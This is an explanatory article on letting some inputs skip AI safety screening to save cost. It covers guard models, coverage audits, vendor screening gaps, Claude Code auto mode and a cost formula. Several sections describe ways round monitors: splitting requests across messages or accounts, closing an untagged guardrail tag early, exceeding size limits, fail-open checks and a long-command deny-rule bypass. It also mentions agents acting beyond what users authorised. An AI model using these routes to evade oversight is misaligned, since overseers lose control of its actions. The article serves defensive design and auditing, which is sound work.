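# Exempting inputs from AI safety screening to save cost, and the splitting attacks that exploit it

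## What safety screening is and what it means to exempt an input

Safety screening is the automatic checking of prompts, replies or tool calls for harmful content by a system separate from the main model's own refusals. Companies that offer chatbots, coding agents and other services built on large language models usually use it. Developers also train the main model, which answers the user, to refuse harmful requests. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) says this training makes the model tend to refuse but does not guarantee it, which is why companies add a second system.

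Every check takes computing power, and most add delay. Some services therefore skip checks on inputs that look trivial, such as a one-word message, a question about cooking, or an agent's request to read a file. An exemption is a rule that lets some inputs skip a check required for others.

### The path of one message

Suppose a bakery runs an assistant whose policy forbids revealing the recipe for the house cake. The recipe is a harmless stand-in for dangerous content. A customer asks the assistant to email her the recipe.

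Her message reaches the service as tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models read and write. An input check screens them before they reach the main model, usually with a guard model, which is a separate classifier or language model. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes a guard model's one job as deciding whether a piece of content is safe and, if it isn't, which policy it breaks. Blocking a message at this point also saves the cost of running the main model.

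If the input check lets the message through, the main model reads it and may still refuse. If it doesn't refuse, the service streams its reply to the customer token by token. A second check reads the reply as it grows, because an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful answer. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reads a short policy statement, then the customer's prompt, then the reply, and gives a verdict at every point of the reply in a single pass. Other systems check in chunks. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding such checks, reads 200 tokens at a time by default. Manohararajah and Thangarasa note that larger chunks mean fewer checks but a longer wait for the first words.

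The second check works better if it also sees the prompt, because a reply that gives every ingredient a code name looks harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had used this disguise against Anthropic's earlier classifiers. The researchers replaced the input check with one that judges the reply together with the prompt.

The customer also wanted an email, so the main model issues a tool call, a structured request for another program to act. A third check can read the call before the program runs it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and can stop an action before it takes effect. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's own prose, so the agent can't use it to persuade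 the classifier to allow an action.

Not every service has all of these checks, and few run their most expensive check on everything. A common arrangement is a cascade, in which a cheap check screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. The escalation rate is the share of traffic passed on, about 10% in one version that Cunningham and colleagues built. The cheap check may be a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, which are numbers the model already computes when processing text.

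### Thresholds and two kinds of error

Most guard models produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The guard in *PGuard* (2026) estimates the probability of each category of harm and flags the text when that probability reaches the category's threshold. Prompts and replies have separate thresholds. If the bakery's guard gives a message a score of 0.4, it flags the message at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5.

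A check's false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Suppose the bakery receives 10,000 messages, and 100 of them are attempts to get the recipe. If the guard flags 90 of those attempts, its false-negative rate is 10%. If it also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless messages, its false-positive rate is 1%. Even at these rates, more than half of the 189 alarms are false, and the proportion would be higher in a service where harmful messages were rarer.

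Lowering either the false-positive rate or the false-negative rate usually raises the other. In Anthropic's figures for the Claude Code classifier, the fast first stage blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Adding a slower second stage to review whatever the first had flagged lowered the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the false-negative rate to 17%.

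The right threshold depends on which error does more harm. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026), on fast screening for medical assistants, notes that a miss there risks clinical or regulatory harm, while a false alarm takes some of a clinician's time. Large consumer services often start instead by fixing the number of refusals they will accept. In one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

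### What sets off an exemption

Suppose the bakery now exempts short messages from its input check, and 4,000 of the 10,000 messages qualify. Ten of those 4,000 are attempts to get the recipe, and the guard would have caught nine of them, so misses rise from 10 to 19. In exchange, the bakery avoids 4,000 checks and about 40 false alarms.

Coverage is the share of messages, or of tokens, that a check processes, and the two shares can differ widely. The bakery's check now covers 60% of messages. But if the short messages average 10 tokens and the others 200, it still covers about 97% of the tokens, so the rule has barely reduced the amount of text the check processes.

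Designers have used or could use at least seven triggers, and each has an honest case behind it.

- Length is the simplest. Most messages of a few words are "thanks" or "shorter, please", and five words seem too few to hold a dangerous request. That intuition needs checking against real traffic. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* warns about carelessly assembled benchmarks in which the unsafe prompts run systematically shorter than the safe ones, and a service whose traffic looked like that would be exempting the wrong end.
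- A topic or a familiar pattern can admit a request. In the system that Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, describe, a match with a list of benign patterns admits a request whatever the other input checks would find. The motive there is to avoid blocking harmless questions. Cost is another possible motive, since most questions about opening hours really are about opening hours.
- Rules about a message's role or position skip text that someone trusted wrote, such as the developer's own instructions, or text that an earlier check has presumably read. Drupal's *Moderation Guardrail*, an add-on for the website software of that name, moderates only the latest user message unless the site's owner changes the setting. Position can also mean a place within the reply: *PGuard* offers an option to score only every few tokens, on the grounds that harm shows up across phrases and seldom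 in a single token.
- Tool type matters for agents. A tool that only reads files cannot change anything, and a programmer can undo an edit inside a project that keeps its past versions. Anthropic gives these reasons for letting such actions run without a call to the classifier.
- User status is tempting because a paying company with a signed contract looks less likely to misbehave than an anonymous account, and a ban would cost it more.
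- Size above a limit works in the opposite direction from length. A guard model can read only so much at once, so a service may let through a very long document unread, or read just the beginning. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumed that a realistic monitor would hold no more than about 32,000 tokens, or some 30 messages of a thousand tokens each. Most people who paste in something longer have a report or a body of code to discuss.
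- A low risk score from one check can excuse the input from the next. In one design in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), the guard scores every prompt but reviews the reply only when the prompt's score falls in a middle band, from 0.30 to 0.90 at the reported setting. A prompt that scores below the band gets an answer that no check reads. Honest users who ask harmless things mostly get harmless answers.

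An exemption always applies to a particular check. The bakery's short messages skip the input check, but a check on replies could still catch the recipe. A good description of an exemption therefore states which check is skipped and which checks still run.

### Exemptions, lenient thresholds and gaps

A lenient threshold differs from an exemption, though the user may not notice the difference. With a lenient threshold, the check scores the input and passes it unless the score is extreme. The service can also keep the score and review it later, which it can't do for an exempt input because the check never runs.

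OpenAI's treatment of vetted users is lenient in this sense. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), approved security researchers and life-science organisations can get some help that is blocked for everyone else, but OpenAI still monitors them. A user's status can also lead to tighter screening. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts it considers higher-risk, with monitors that use more context.

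*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a cascade of three stages, from simple text patterns to a large classifier, in which a stage can block a prompt, allow it or escalate it to the next. A prompt that the second stage allows never reaches the third, but the second stage has checked it and classified it as harmless, so it belongs with the lenient cases. The unread reply in the Jev design is exempt, because the score used to skip screening it came from a different text.

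Some inputs go unchecked even though nobody wrote a rule to exempt them. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and sorts the outcomes into checked, bypassed and prevented. If the agent's code opens a network connection directly, it bypasses a checkpoint on the route to outside tools. The content sent this way goes unchecked, as it would under an exemption, but an exemption has an author who can give the reason for it and withdraw it.

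### Memory, and two ways to split a request

A stateless check judges one message with no memory of earlier ones. A stateful monitor judges a message together with earlier messages, sessions or accounts. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) defines the distinction formally. A stateless classifier C takes the current message xₜ and returns C(xₜ), which is 1 for reject and 0 for allow. A stateful classifier Cₛ(xₜ, Sₜ₋₁) also takes a stored state, which starts empty, and then updates it by some rule U, so that Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ). The defender chooses whether the state covers one conversation, one account, or patterns across all users.

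By their account, most deployed defences are stateless. Sometimes a service cannot avoid this. OpenAI notes that some requests to its API carry no lasting conversation identifier, so its monitor for misbehaving agents can inspect each request but cannot link them into a sequence.

The lack of memory matters because of splitting attacks, in which a user divides a harmful request into pieces that each look harmless. The two kinds of splitting attack call for different defences.

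Text splitting cuts the wording of one request into fragments that the model reassembles in its context, the text it reads when it answers. A customer who wants the bakery's recipe might scatter the words "house", "cake" and "recipe" through a long, dull message about something else, then ask the model to put them together and answer the result. Anthropic calls this a reconstruction attack. The whole request exists inside the service, at least after the model has assembled it. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often become detectable when the model starts to reply.

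Task decomposition means asking separate, individually innocent questions and combining the answers. The customer asks on Monday how much flour a sponge of that size needs, on Tuesday how hot the oven should be, and later in the week whether to beat the butter with the sugar first. Any home baker might ask the same things, and she never mentions the house cake. She puts the answers together into the recipe only at home.

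Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that stateless checks cannot solve the problem by judging each request better, because the request is the same one that honest users send. Only a monitor that sees several of the questions together has evidence of the attack, and the customer can make it harder to see them together by using more than one account.

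Anyone deciding on an exemption has to judge whether the money or time saved justifies missing what the skipped check would have caught. Skipping 4,000 checks on the bakery's short messages seemed to lose only nine catches, but that count didn't account for customers changing their messages to avoid the check. A customer who knows the rule can split her request into messages short enough to qualify, and the exemption then loses more than nine catches. If she asks about flour and oven temperatures instead, a stateless input check would probably have passed every question anyway, so skipping it loses almost nothing.

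## Listing the exemptions a system already has

The bakery knows about its short-message exemption because it wrote the rule. Other exemptions come with purchased software, as default settings or size limits deep in the documentation, and some arise only from how two products work together. A team considering a new exemption should first list the existing ones, because skipping the input check is much riskier if a default setting already skips the output check on the same conversations.

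### Making the list

1. Draw every path by which text reaches the main model or leaves it. The developer's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, uploaded files, tool descriptions and tool results all enter the model's context along with what the user types. Replies and tool calls leave it. A service with both a website and an API has two sets of paths.
2. For each path, write down which checks run on it and what each check never reads.
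3. Write down what happens when a check cannot finish, because the text is too long or the guard model is offline.
4. Send a harmless test down each path to confirm that the check runs.
5. For each gap, record who created it and why, which other checks still read the text, and whether a user can bring the gap about on purpose.
6. Compute coverage from a log of real traffic.

The fourth step is needed even if the settings page lists the checks, because a listed check may not be running. *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails*, the documentation of a gateway that forwards requests to models, warns that a guardrail inspects no traffic until an administrator attaches it to something. The bakery could set its guard to block the word "marzipan", then place the word in a customer's message, an uploaded file, a tool result and so on, and see where it gets through. It should repeat the test for each type of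 filter, since two filters in the same product can cover different text.

### Computing coverage from a log

Suppose the bakery's input check skips the developer's instructions, tool results and very short messages, and reads only the first 2,000 tokens of everything else. This invented log lists eight pieces of text that reached the main model one morning.

| Text | Tokens | Tokens the check read | Reason for the gap |
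|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | 490 | 0 | Role |
| "Good morning" | 5 | 0 | Short |
| Question about opening hours | 50 | 50 | |
| Order for a birthday cake | 150 | 150 | |
| Supplier's web page, fetched by a tool | 1,000 | 0 | Tool result |
| Wedding plan pasted in by a customer | 3,000 | 2,000 | Over the size limit |
| Question about allergens | 300 | 300 | |
| "Thanks" | 5 | 0 | Short |
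| Total | 5,000 | 2,500 | |

If piece i has wᵢ tokens and the check reads rᵢ of them, coverage by tokens is Σrᵢ / Σwᵢ, here 2,500 / 5,000, or 50%. Coverage by messages is the share of pieces read in full (rᵢ = wᵢ), here three of eight, or 37.5%. The check also read part of a fourth piece, the wedding plan. Counting that piece as covered would raise coverage by messages to 50%, but the figure would not reflect the 1,000 unread tokens at the end of the plan.

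Token coverage also depends on the denominator. If the bakery counts only what customers wrote, coverage rises to 2,500 of 3,510 tokens, or 71%. That is a fair measure for customers' messages, but it leaves out the supplier's web page, which someone outside the bakery wrote.

Sorting the unread tokens by reason is often the most useful part of the exercise. In this log, the short-message rule accounts for half of the pieces that went wholly unread, but only 10 of the 2,500 unread tokens, which makes it the smallest gap by volume. The size limit and the tool-result rule account for 1,000 tokens each. The list should still include small gaps, because volume isn't the same as risk.

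### Text that counts as trusted or already checked

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to language models through Bedrock, which offers configurable screening called guardrails. A developer can put tags around part of a prompt, and guardrails then process only the text inside them, according to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*. A developer might leave the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) untagged because they wrote it, search results because they may come from trusted sources, and earlier turns because they "may have already been evaluated by guardrails". AWS also says that screening less text improves performance and reduces cost.

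Some of those reasons are stronger than others. A developer's fixed instructions are the same for every user, so a single review can replace thousands of checks, as long as the software doesn't insert users' own words into the instructions. Search results deserve trust only if outsiders can't edit the source. The last reason holds only if the earlier checks ran, and the word "may" means the developer decides whether to run them.

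If the tag is the same in every request, a malicious user can close it early and leave the rest of a message unchecked. AWS therefore recommends a new random tag for each request. If a prompt has no tags, most guardrail filters check all of it, but the filter for prompt attacks doesn't work.

Bedrock's Converse interface, which developers use for chat applications, has a similar mechanism. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* warns that once a developer marks any block of a conversation for checking, the guardrail skips every unmarked block, but it later describes a case where a word filter still applies to unmarked text. It also lists system prompts among the fields that guardrails evaluate, then explains that this happens only if the developer marks them. A developer could easily misunderstand which text gets checked, which is a good argument for the marzipan test.

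Tool use leaves a larger gap. On this interface, guardrail filters don't evaluate tool results, tool definitions, or the arguments that the model writes into a tool call. An agent that browses the web may take in most of its text through tool results. Agentgateway, a program that sits between applications and models, can apply the same kind of guardrail with different coverage. According to its *Bedrock Guardrails* documentation, a request check covers tool results by default but not tool-call arguments. A company that uses both routes needs a separate entry for each in its list of exemptions.

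Bedrock can also report coverage. In a sample record from AWS, the guardrail checked 39 of 72 characters, or 54%. The numbers match an example in the same documentation, where the developer marks a 39-character playlist request for screening and leaves a 33-character instruction unmarked. A developer who stores the coverage figure for every request has already done much of the coverage calculation, but would still need to check whether the total includes tool results.

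In April 2026 AWS described how administrators can override such choices across an account. One setting applies the guardrail to everything, regardless of what the caller has tagged, and AWS calls it the safer default for administrators who don't want to depend on callers.

A related exemption covers everything except the user's latest message. *BedrockGuardrailConfig*, from the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, describes an option that marks only the latest user message for checking, to improve performance and reduce costs in long conversations. The option is off by default. The code looks for the last user message that contains text or an image, since tool results may come after what the user typed. Under Bedrock's rule about unmarked blocks, most filters don't check the rest of the conversation when this option is on.

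Checking only the latest message can save a lot, because a chat service normally resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn. If a conversation runs for ten turns, and in each the customer writes 100 tokens and the model answers with 200, the model receives 14,500 tokens over the ten requests. The check reads only 1,000 of them, about 7%, but that includes every customer message once. Both facts belong in the list, because a reader given only the percentage might think most customer messages go unchecked, and a reader told only that every message is checked might think the check reads everything the model does.

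Whether the system checks "every message" depends on who stores the conversation history. If the bakery's own server stores it, each earlier message was checked when it was the latest. If the service accepts a history from the caller's software, the caller can include earlier turns that were never checked.

Drupal's moderation guardrail applies the latest-message rule by default, though cost explains the rule less well there. According to the documentation, one suitable moderation service, OpenAI's, is free to call, so the rule saves a site using that service time but not fees. The guardrail never checks the model's replies, and it lets input other than chat through unchecked. The owner can have it check every user message, but it sends each one to the moderation service separately, so no two messages are checked together.

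### Long text and failed checks

Model Armor, Google Cloud's screening service, screens up to 65,536 tokens for jailbreaks, harmful content and child sexual abuse material, and up to about 130,000 tokens of English text for sensitive data. It doesn't scan files or images above 4 MB, and it scans only the first 256 web addresses in a prompt or reply.

If a Model Armor filter finds a match, it returns a code for a match. If it finds none, it returns a code for no match when the text is within the size limit, and `EXECUTION_SKIPPED`, with a note giving the reason, when the text exceeds it. The customer's software then has to handle each code, and a programmer who blocks only on a match has turned the size limit into an exemption, perhaps without noticing.

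Treating "skipped" as a pass can even let through text in which a filter found a match. Customers can write exclusion rules, which tell a filter to disregard certain matches, but Model Armor applies those rules only to the first 130,000 tokens. If a longer text triggers a match that no exclusion rule covers in that first part, Google Cloud returns "skipped" because an exclusion might apply later in the text.

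A service can avoid most of this by cutting long text into pieces and checking each one. Cloudflare, which runs a gateway between applications and models, does this. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* gives a usual delay of about 500 milliseconds per request, and more for longer text. Google's real-time streaming mode also has no token limit.

Failures are harder to find in a log, because a check that never returned a result may leave no record. A system fails closed if it blocks traffic when a check breaks, and fails open if it lets the traffic through. Cloudflare's gateway can do either, depending on whether customers set each category of harm to block, flag or ignore. If the guard model doesn't respond, the gateway blocks the request when at least one category is set to block. Otherwise, if a category is set to flag, the request proceeds without evaluation, which Cloudflare explains as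 giving priority to availability. A flagged request would have gone ahead anyway, so the failure removes only the log entry, which matters to anyone who reviews flags later.

Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes a setting for each guardrail that lets the developer choose whether to block a request when the moderation call itself fails. Drupal's guardrail stops the request when the site has no working moderation provider. That is safer than letting a forgotten setting silently turn screening off, and the site owner will quickly find out about the problem.

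Coverage can also look complete when a check's verdict has no effect. On one of Cloudflare's two interfaces, the gateway evaluates a streamed reply and logs the result, but the user receives the whole reply regardless. The other interface holds the reply until the evaluation finishes. A coverage calculation would count both as 100%, so the list needs a column for whether each check can block content.

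Random failures and size limits also need different treatment. If the guard model is offline for one request in a thousand, and nobody can predict which, the system will miss on average about a thousandth of what the check would have caught. With a size limit, a user can deliberately exceed it and skip the check every time.

### The three tiers of Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is one of the best-documented exemptions in wide use. Anthropic introduced it on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Until then, users mostly chose between approving the agent's actions one at a time and switching the prompts off entirely. In auto mode, a classifier handles the approvals, but only for some actions. Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three tiers.

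The first tier is a fixed list of tools that can't modify anything, such as those for reading files and searching text, plus any actions the user's settings always allow. The second tier is writing and editing files inside the project folder. These changes skip the classifier because checking them would slow routine coding, and because version control keeps the earlier versions for review. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

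Each exemption lets an action skip only the classifier. When the agent reads a file without classifier review, a separate probe still scans the contents for planted instructions before the agent receives them. The classifier can also check an exempted edit later, if the agent tries to run the edited file.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a narrower second tier than the original design. Edits to protected files now go to the classifier even if they are inside the project folder and a user's rule allows them. The protected files include the version-control system's own files, the scripts that run when a shell starts, and Claude Code's settings. Version control is a weak reason to exempt these files, since a changed setting can affect what other programs do before anyone reviews it.

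Users' own rules were the biggest hole in the first tier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed whole programming-language interpreters, which is nearly the same thing in practice. These broad rules would have let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier, so auto mode suspends them while it runs and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. Anthropic admits that any list of rules to drop will be incomplete. But a company that listed only the exemptions its own engineers had written would have missed those that about half of its users had added.

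Auto mode also has a small exemption for repeated actions. When the classifier allows a connection to a network address, auto mode reuses that verdict for identical connections until new content enters the conversation.

On 14 August 2026 auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except where users or administrators had fixed another setting. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. Under the previous default, a person had to approve each ordinary edit within a project. In auto mode, neither a person nor the classifier judges these edits beforehand. The announcement describes auto mode as a system that "routes each tool call through a classifier", but the documentation lists actions that skip it. The documentation, or the code if it is available, is therefore a better source for a list of exemptions.

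### When Claude Code stopped checking long commands

A flaw in Claude Code that became known in spring 2026 shows how a performance limit can exempt commands from a rule that users thought was absolute. The program lets users write deny rules, which forbid particular commands. IT Brief New Zealand's *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (2026) reports that researchers studying the program's leaked source code found a fixed limit on the number of security checks it would perform on a long chain of commands. Above the limit, the program stopped enforcing deny rules and asked the user for approval instead. Cyber Security News' *Critical Claude Code Flaw Silently Bypasses Developer-Configured Security Rules* attributes the limit to a performance optimisation, citing the security company Adversa.

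Asking the user is a much weaker fallback than denying the request, even when someone is there to answer. Many companies run coding agents in automated pipelines where nobody is present, or where the software approves requests automatically. When users do see permission prompts, they approve 97% of them, Anthropic reports. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it, and the share fell to about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic published the result while arguing for fewer prompts. Still, the rate would have to be several times higher before a prompt could replace a rule that blocks the command.

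Releases in April fixed the problem, but it's hard to say which one removed the limit. VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* credits the version of 1 April. That version's entry in Anthropic's *Changelog* mentions "deny-rule degradation", but in a list of fixes to the tool for PowerShell, a command shell used mainly on Windows. The program could evidently lose a denial in more than one place. The release of 9 April fixed some cases in which deny rules for Bash, the usual shell on Linux, turned into prompts. The next day's release fixed another, in which a user's own script could downgrade a denial to a prompt.

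The simplest remedy is to run the fast rules before applying any limit. Checking a command against a list of forbidden ones takes almost no time next to a call to a language model, so a program can check the whole chain, however long, and limit only the slower analysis. Similarly, the bakery's guard model stops after 2,000 tokens of the pasted wedding plan, but a plain word search could cover all 3,000.

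If the expensive analysis still can't finish, the program should deny the action. Some honest users will have very long commands refused, but they can run them in shorter parts that the program can check. Auto mode now denies an action when its classifier returns no verdict on it. Anthropic also mentions network connections being denied when a conversation becomes too long for the classifier to read.

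### No public example for short messages

No major provider appears to document a rule that lets short messages skip screening. Model Armor's published limits affect long text, and the *Content Length Guardrail* in WSO2's API management product rejects prompts that are too short. The guardrail's example configuration sets the minimum length at 20 and the maximum at 1,500.

Companies have little reason to publish rules of this kind, so private ones may well exist. Without a public record, a team considering the bakery's exemption can't check how such a rule performed, what it saved, or whether anyone abused it. The team will have to work from its own traffic and from studies of systems that screened everything.

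## Calculating what an exemption saves

The bakery can use its own traffic and its guard's prices to calculate what a short-message exemption would save, though it can't look up what one has saved anyone else. The saving depends mostly on whether a long message costs more to check than a short one. If it does, skipping short messages saves very little.

### What one check costs

Checking a message costs money, can keep the customer waiting, and sometimes blocks a harmless message. The guard model needs more computing to process a longer message, but some of its work is the same for every message. Many guards first read a policy prompt, a set of written instructions about what to flag, which can be far longer than the message itself. The guard then writes a verdict, which takes the same number of tokens however long the message is.

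Adding these up over the exempted messages gives the saving:

S = Σ [F + a(kP + nᵢ) + bv + tdᵢ + qm] − R

- S is the saving, and the sum runs over every exempted message i.
- F is any fixed charge for a call, such as a minimum fee.
- a is the price of one input token, nᵢ is the number of tokens in the message, and P is the number in the policy prompt.
- k is the fraction of the full price that the service pays for the policy prompt. It is 1 if the guard processes the prompt afresh each time, and lower if the service caches it.
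- b is the price of one output token, and v is the number of tokens in the verdict.
- dᵢ is the delay in seconds that the check adds for the user, and t is what a second of delay costs the service.
- q is the share of exempted messages that the check would have flagged wrongly, and m is the cost of one false alarm.
- R is the cost of running the exemption itself. Counting a message's tokens costs almost nothing, but an exemption for safe topics needs something to identify the topic, and that could cost as much as the check.

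The harm from attacks that the check would have caught isn't in the formula. It belongs on the other side of the decision.

### One exemption, three savings

This example reuses the bakery's 10,000 messages, with 4,000 short ones of 10 tokens each and 6,000 long ones, this time of 300 tokens each. It leaves out delay and false alarms for now.

If the screening cost is proportional to the number of tokens in the message, exempting the short messages saves 2.2% of the cost, because they account for 40,000 of the 1,840,000 tokens.

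If every call also includes an uncached 500-token policy prompt, screening a short message takes 510 tokens and a long one takes 800. The exemption then saves 2,040,000 of 6,840,000 tokens, or 29.8%. About 98% of that saving comes from processing the policy prompt 4,000 fewer times.

If every call costs the same, the exemption saves 40%, the short messages' share of the traffic.

These are shares of the screening cost, which is only part of the cost of running the service. If screening adds a fraction h to the main model's compute, it makes up h / (1 + h) of the total compute. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite two values of h from Anthropic, 23.7% for its first classifiers and roughly 1% for the later cascade. Screening is therefore 19.2% of the total in the first case and about 1% in the second.

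| What the cost of a check follows | Share of screening cost saved | Share of total compute saved if screening adds 23.7% | Share of total compute saved if screening adds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the message | 2.2% | 0.42% | 0.02% |
| Message plus uncached 500-token policy | 29.8% | 5.7% | 0.30% |
| Number of calls | 40% | 7.7% | 0.40% |

The last two columns are upper limits, because they are calculated as if all screening were input checks. The exemption doesn't affect reply checks, so if those make up half the screening cost, the savings halve. The bottom right of the table is also unrealistic. A system that adds only 1% usually relies on a probe, which doesn't process a policy prompt, so the saving would probably be closer to 0.02% than to 0.4%.

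### Current prices

AWS charges for guardrails by the text unit, which holds up to 1,000 characters. As of August 2026, the *Amazon Bedrock* pricing page lists the content filter and the filter for topics that a developer wants to keep out at $0.15 each per 1,000 units. AWS rounds each text up to a whole unit, so checking "thanks" costs as much as checking a 1,000-character paragraph.

English text has roughly four characters per token, so the bakery's short messages take one unit each and its long ones, at about 1,200 characters, take two. Screening all 10,000 messages with the content filter costs $2.40, and the exemption saves $0.60, or 25%. If the long messages were slightly shorter and fit into one unit each, the exemption would still save $0.60, or 40% of the smaller bill.

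At 60 cents per 10,000 messages, the exemption saves $60 a month for a service that handles a million messages a month. Paying an engineer to spend an hour or two a month maintaining and auditing it would probably cost more than that. A service with a billion messages a month would save $60,000 a month, which could pay for a lot of auditing.

Replies often cost more to screen than prompts. In an AWS example, a support chatbot receives 1,000 queries an hour, averaging 200 characters, and answers each with 1,500 characters. Screening this traffic with two filters costs $0.90 an hour, of which $0.60 is for replies, so exempting every query would save only $0.30 an hour. AWS doesn't charge for its word filters, so exempting inputs only from those saves no fees.

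These prices can change quickly. AWS cut the content filter's price by 80% in December 2024, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). Before the cut, the bakery's exemption would have saved $3.00 per 10,000 messages. Prices also vary by location. The content filter costs about €0.26 per 1,000 units in AWS's separate European cloud, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*.

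Other guards have a price per token. AWS offers gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI guard model that reasons from a policy in its prompt, for $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens in its main US regions. With the 500-token policy and 200 tokens of reasoning per verdict, the bakery would pay $0.88 for all 10,000 messages and save $0.30, or 34%, with the exemption. The reasoning brings the percentage saved closer to 40% because the guard writes about as much for a short message as for a long one.

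### Current delays

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn across guard models. Much of the variation depends on how many tokens the guard writes and what the measurement includes.

- Manohararajah and Thangarasa timed models of two guard sizes on an NVIDIA B300, a data-centre GPU. A 14-token verdict took 26.8 ms from a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 39.0 ms from one with 4 billion. Those times cover writing the verdict but not reading the message. The researchers work for Exstill, which is designing a chip to take over this job from GPUs, so its sales case depends on the GPU looking slow. They estimate that hand-tuned software would roughly halve their chip's advantage.
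- *RealGuard* (2026), which has no such chip to sell, reports similar times for verdicts of about 15 tokens: 29, 50 and 68 ms for guards with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. A written explanation of the verdict adds another 218 to 245 ms.
- Meta's Prompt Guard 2 consists of two much smaller classifiers that look for jailbreaks and planted instructions. Manohararajah and Thangarasa quote its model card as giving 92.4 ms for the larger and 19.3 ms for the smaller, on an older A100 GPU with 512 tokens of text.
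- The half-second delay that Cloudflare gives is for Llama Guard 3, a guard with 8 billion parameters. Since a model of that size can write a short verdict in under 70 ms, most of the half second probably goes on other things, such as queues and network trips.
- The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) reasons about each tool call before an agent makes it. It takes 600 ms and writes 196 tokens per call.

To compare guards fairly, Artificial Analysis sent the same 450 prompts to each model, one at a time, after discarding 20 warm-up requests. It ran all but one of the models on similar GPUs and timed them on the serving machine, so the results for those models exclude time spent on the network or in queues. The bakery could repeat this test on its own system under normal load, timing 10-token and 300-token messages separately. The exemption will cut total checking time by about 40% if the two times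 are nearly the same, but by much less if the long messages take far longer.

A customer who waits three seconds for a reply won't notice another 40 ms of delay, so t is close to zero for the bakery. Half a second is easier to notice, and an agent can run many checks in a row. StepGuard's test agent made 4.22 tool calls per task, and checking them added 2.53 seconds, or 7.24% of the time the task took. Exempting half of those calls would save about 3.6% of that time.

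### False alarms can cost more than the computing

Exempting the bakery's 4,000 short messages avoids about 40 false alarms. If each false alarm costs the bakery 50 cents in lost orders and apologies, the exemption saves $20 on false alarms and 60 cents in AWS fees. Even when a team proposes an exemption to save computing, the main benefit may therefore be that fewer customers are annoyed by false alarms.

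That $20 depends on q, which varies even more than the delays. On two public collections of ordinary prompts, the versions of *PGuard* flagged between 3.7% and 5.1% of queries on average. At those rates, the bakery's 4,000 short messages would cause about 150 to 200 false alarms. Manohararajah and Thangarasa report that Anthropic's cascade refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic, which would give the bakery two. Short messages may cause fewer false alarms than average, since few guards are likely to flag a message like "thanks". The bakery should measure q on the messages it plans to exempt.

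If false alarms turn out to be the main cost, a more lenient threshold for short messages would be a better remedy than an exemption. It would remove most of the false alarms and still leave every message checked.

Switching to a smaller guard to save time can cause many more false alarms. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) compared five models for the guard on Uber's customer-facing agents. The fastest had a median time of 81 ms but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. Uber chose a model that took 95 ms and approved at least 99%.

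### Saving money while still checking every message

Several other methods cut the same costs, and some of them save more than the exemption would.

**Caching.** A guard that processes the same policy prompt every time can store the results and reuse them. At Uber, the shared instructions and policy make up about 93% of the guard's input tokens, so caching them avoids most of the computation. AWS charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens on some of its main models, though it lists no such discount for gpt-oss-safeguard. If the bakery got that rate, k would be 0.1 and its 500-token policy would cost as much as 50 tokens. Screening all 10,000 messages would then cost as much as 2,340,000 full-price tokens instead of 6,840,000. That saves 66%, more than twice what the exemption saves. Exempting the short messages as well would save only another 3.5% of the original cost.

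Caching doesn't make the guard less accurate, but it has practical limits. The policy has to come first in the prompt and stay the same word for word, so a service that writes a different policy for each customer gains less. Messages also have to arrive often enough to reuse the cached text before it expires. For some models AWS charges 25% more than usual to put text into a cache for 30 minutes, and a bakery that gets one message an hour would pay the extra without reusing the cache.

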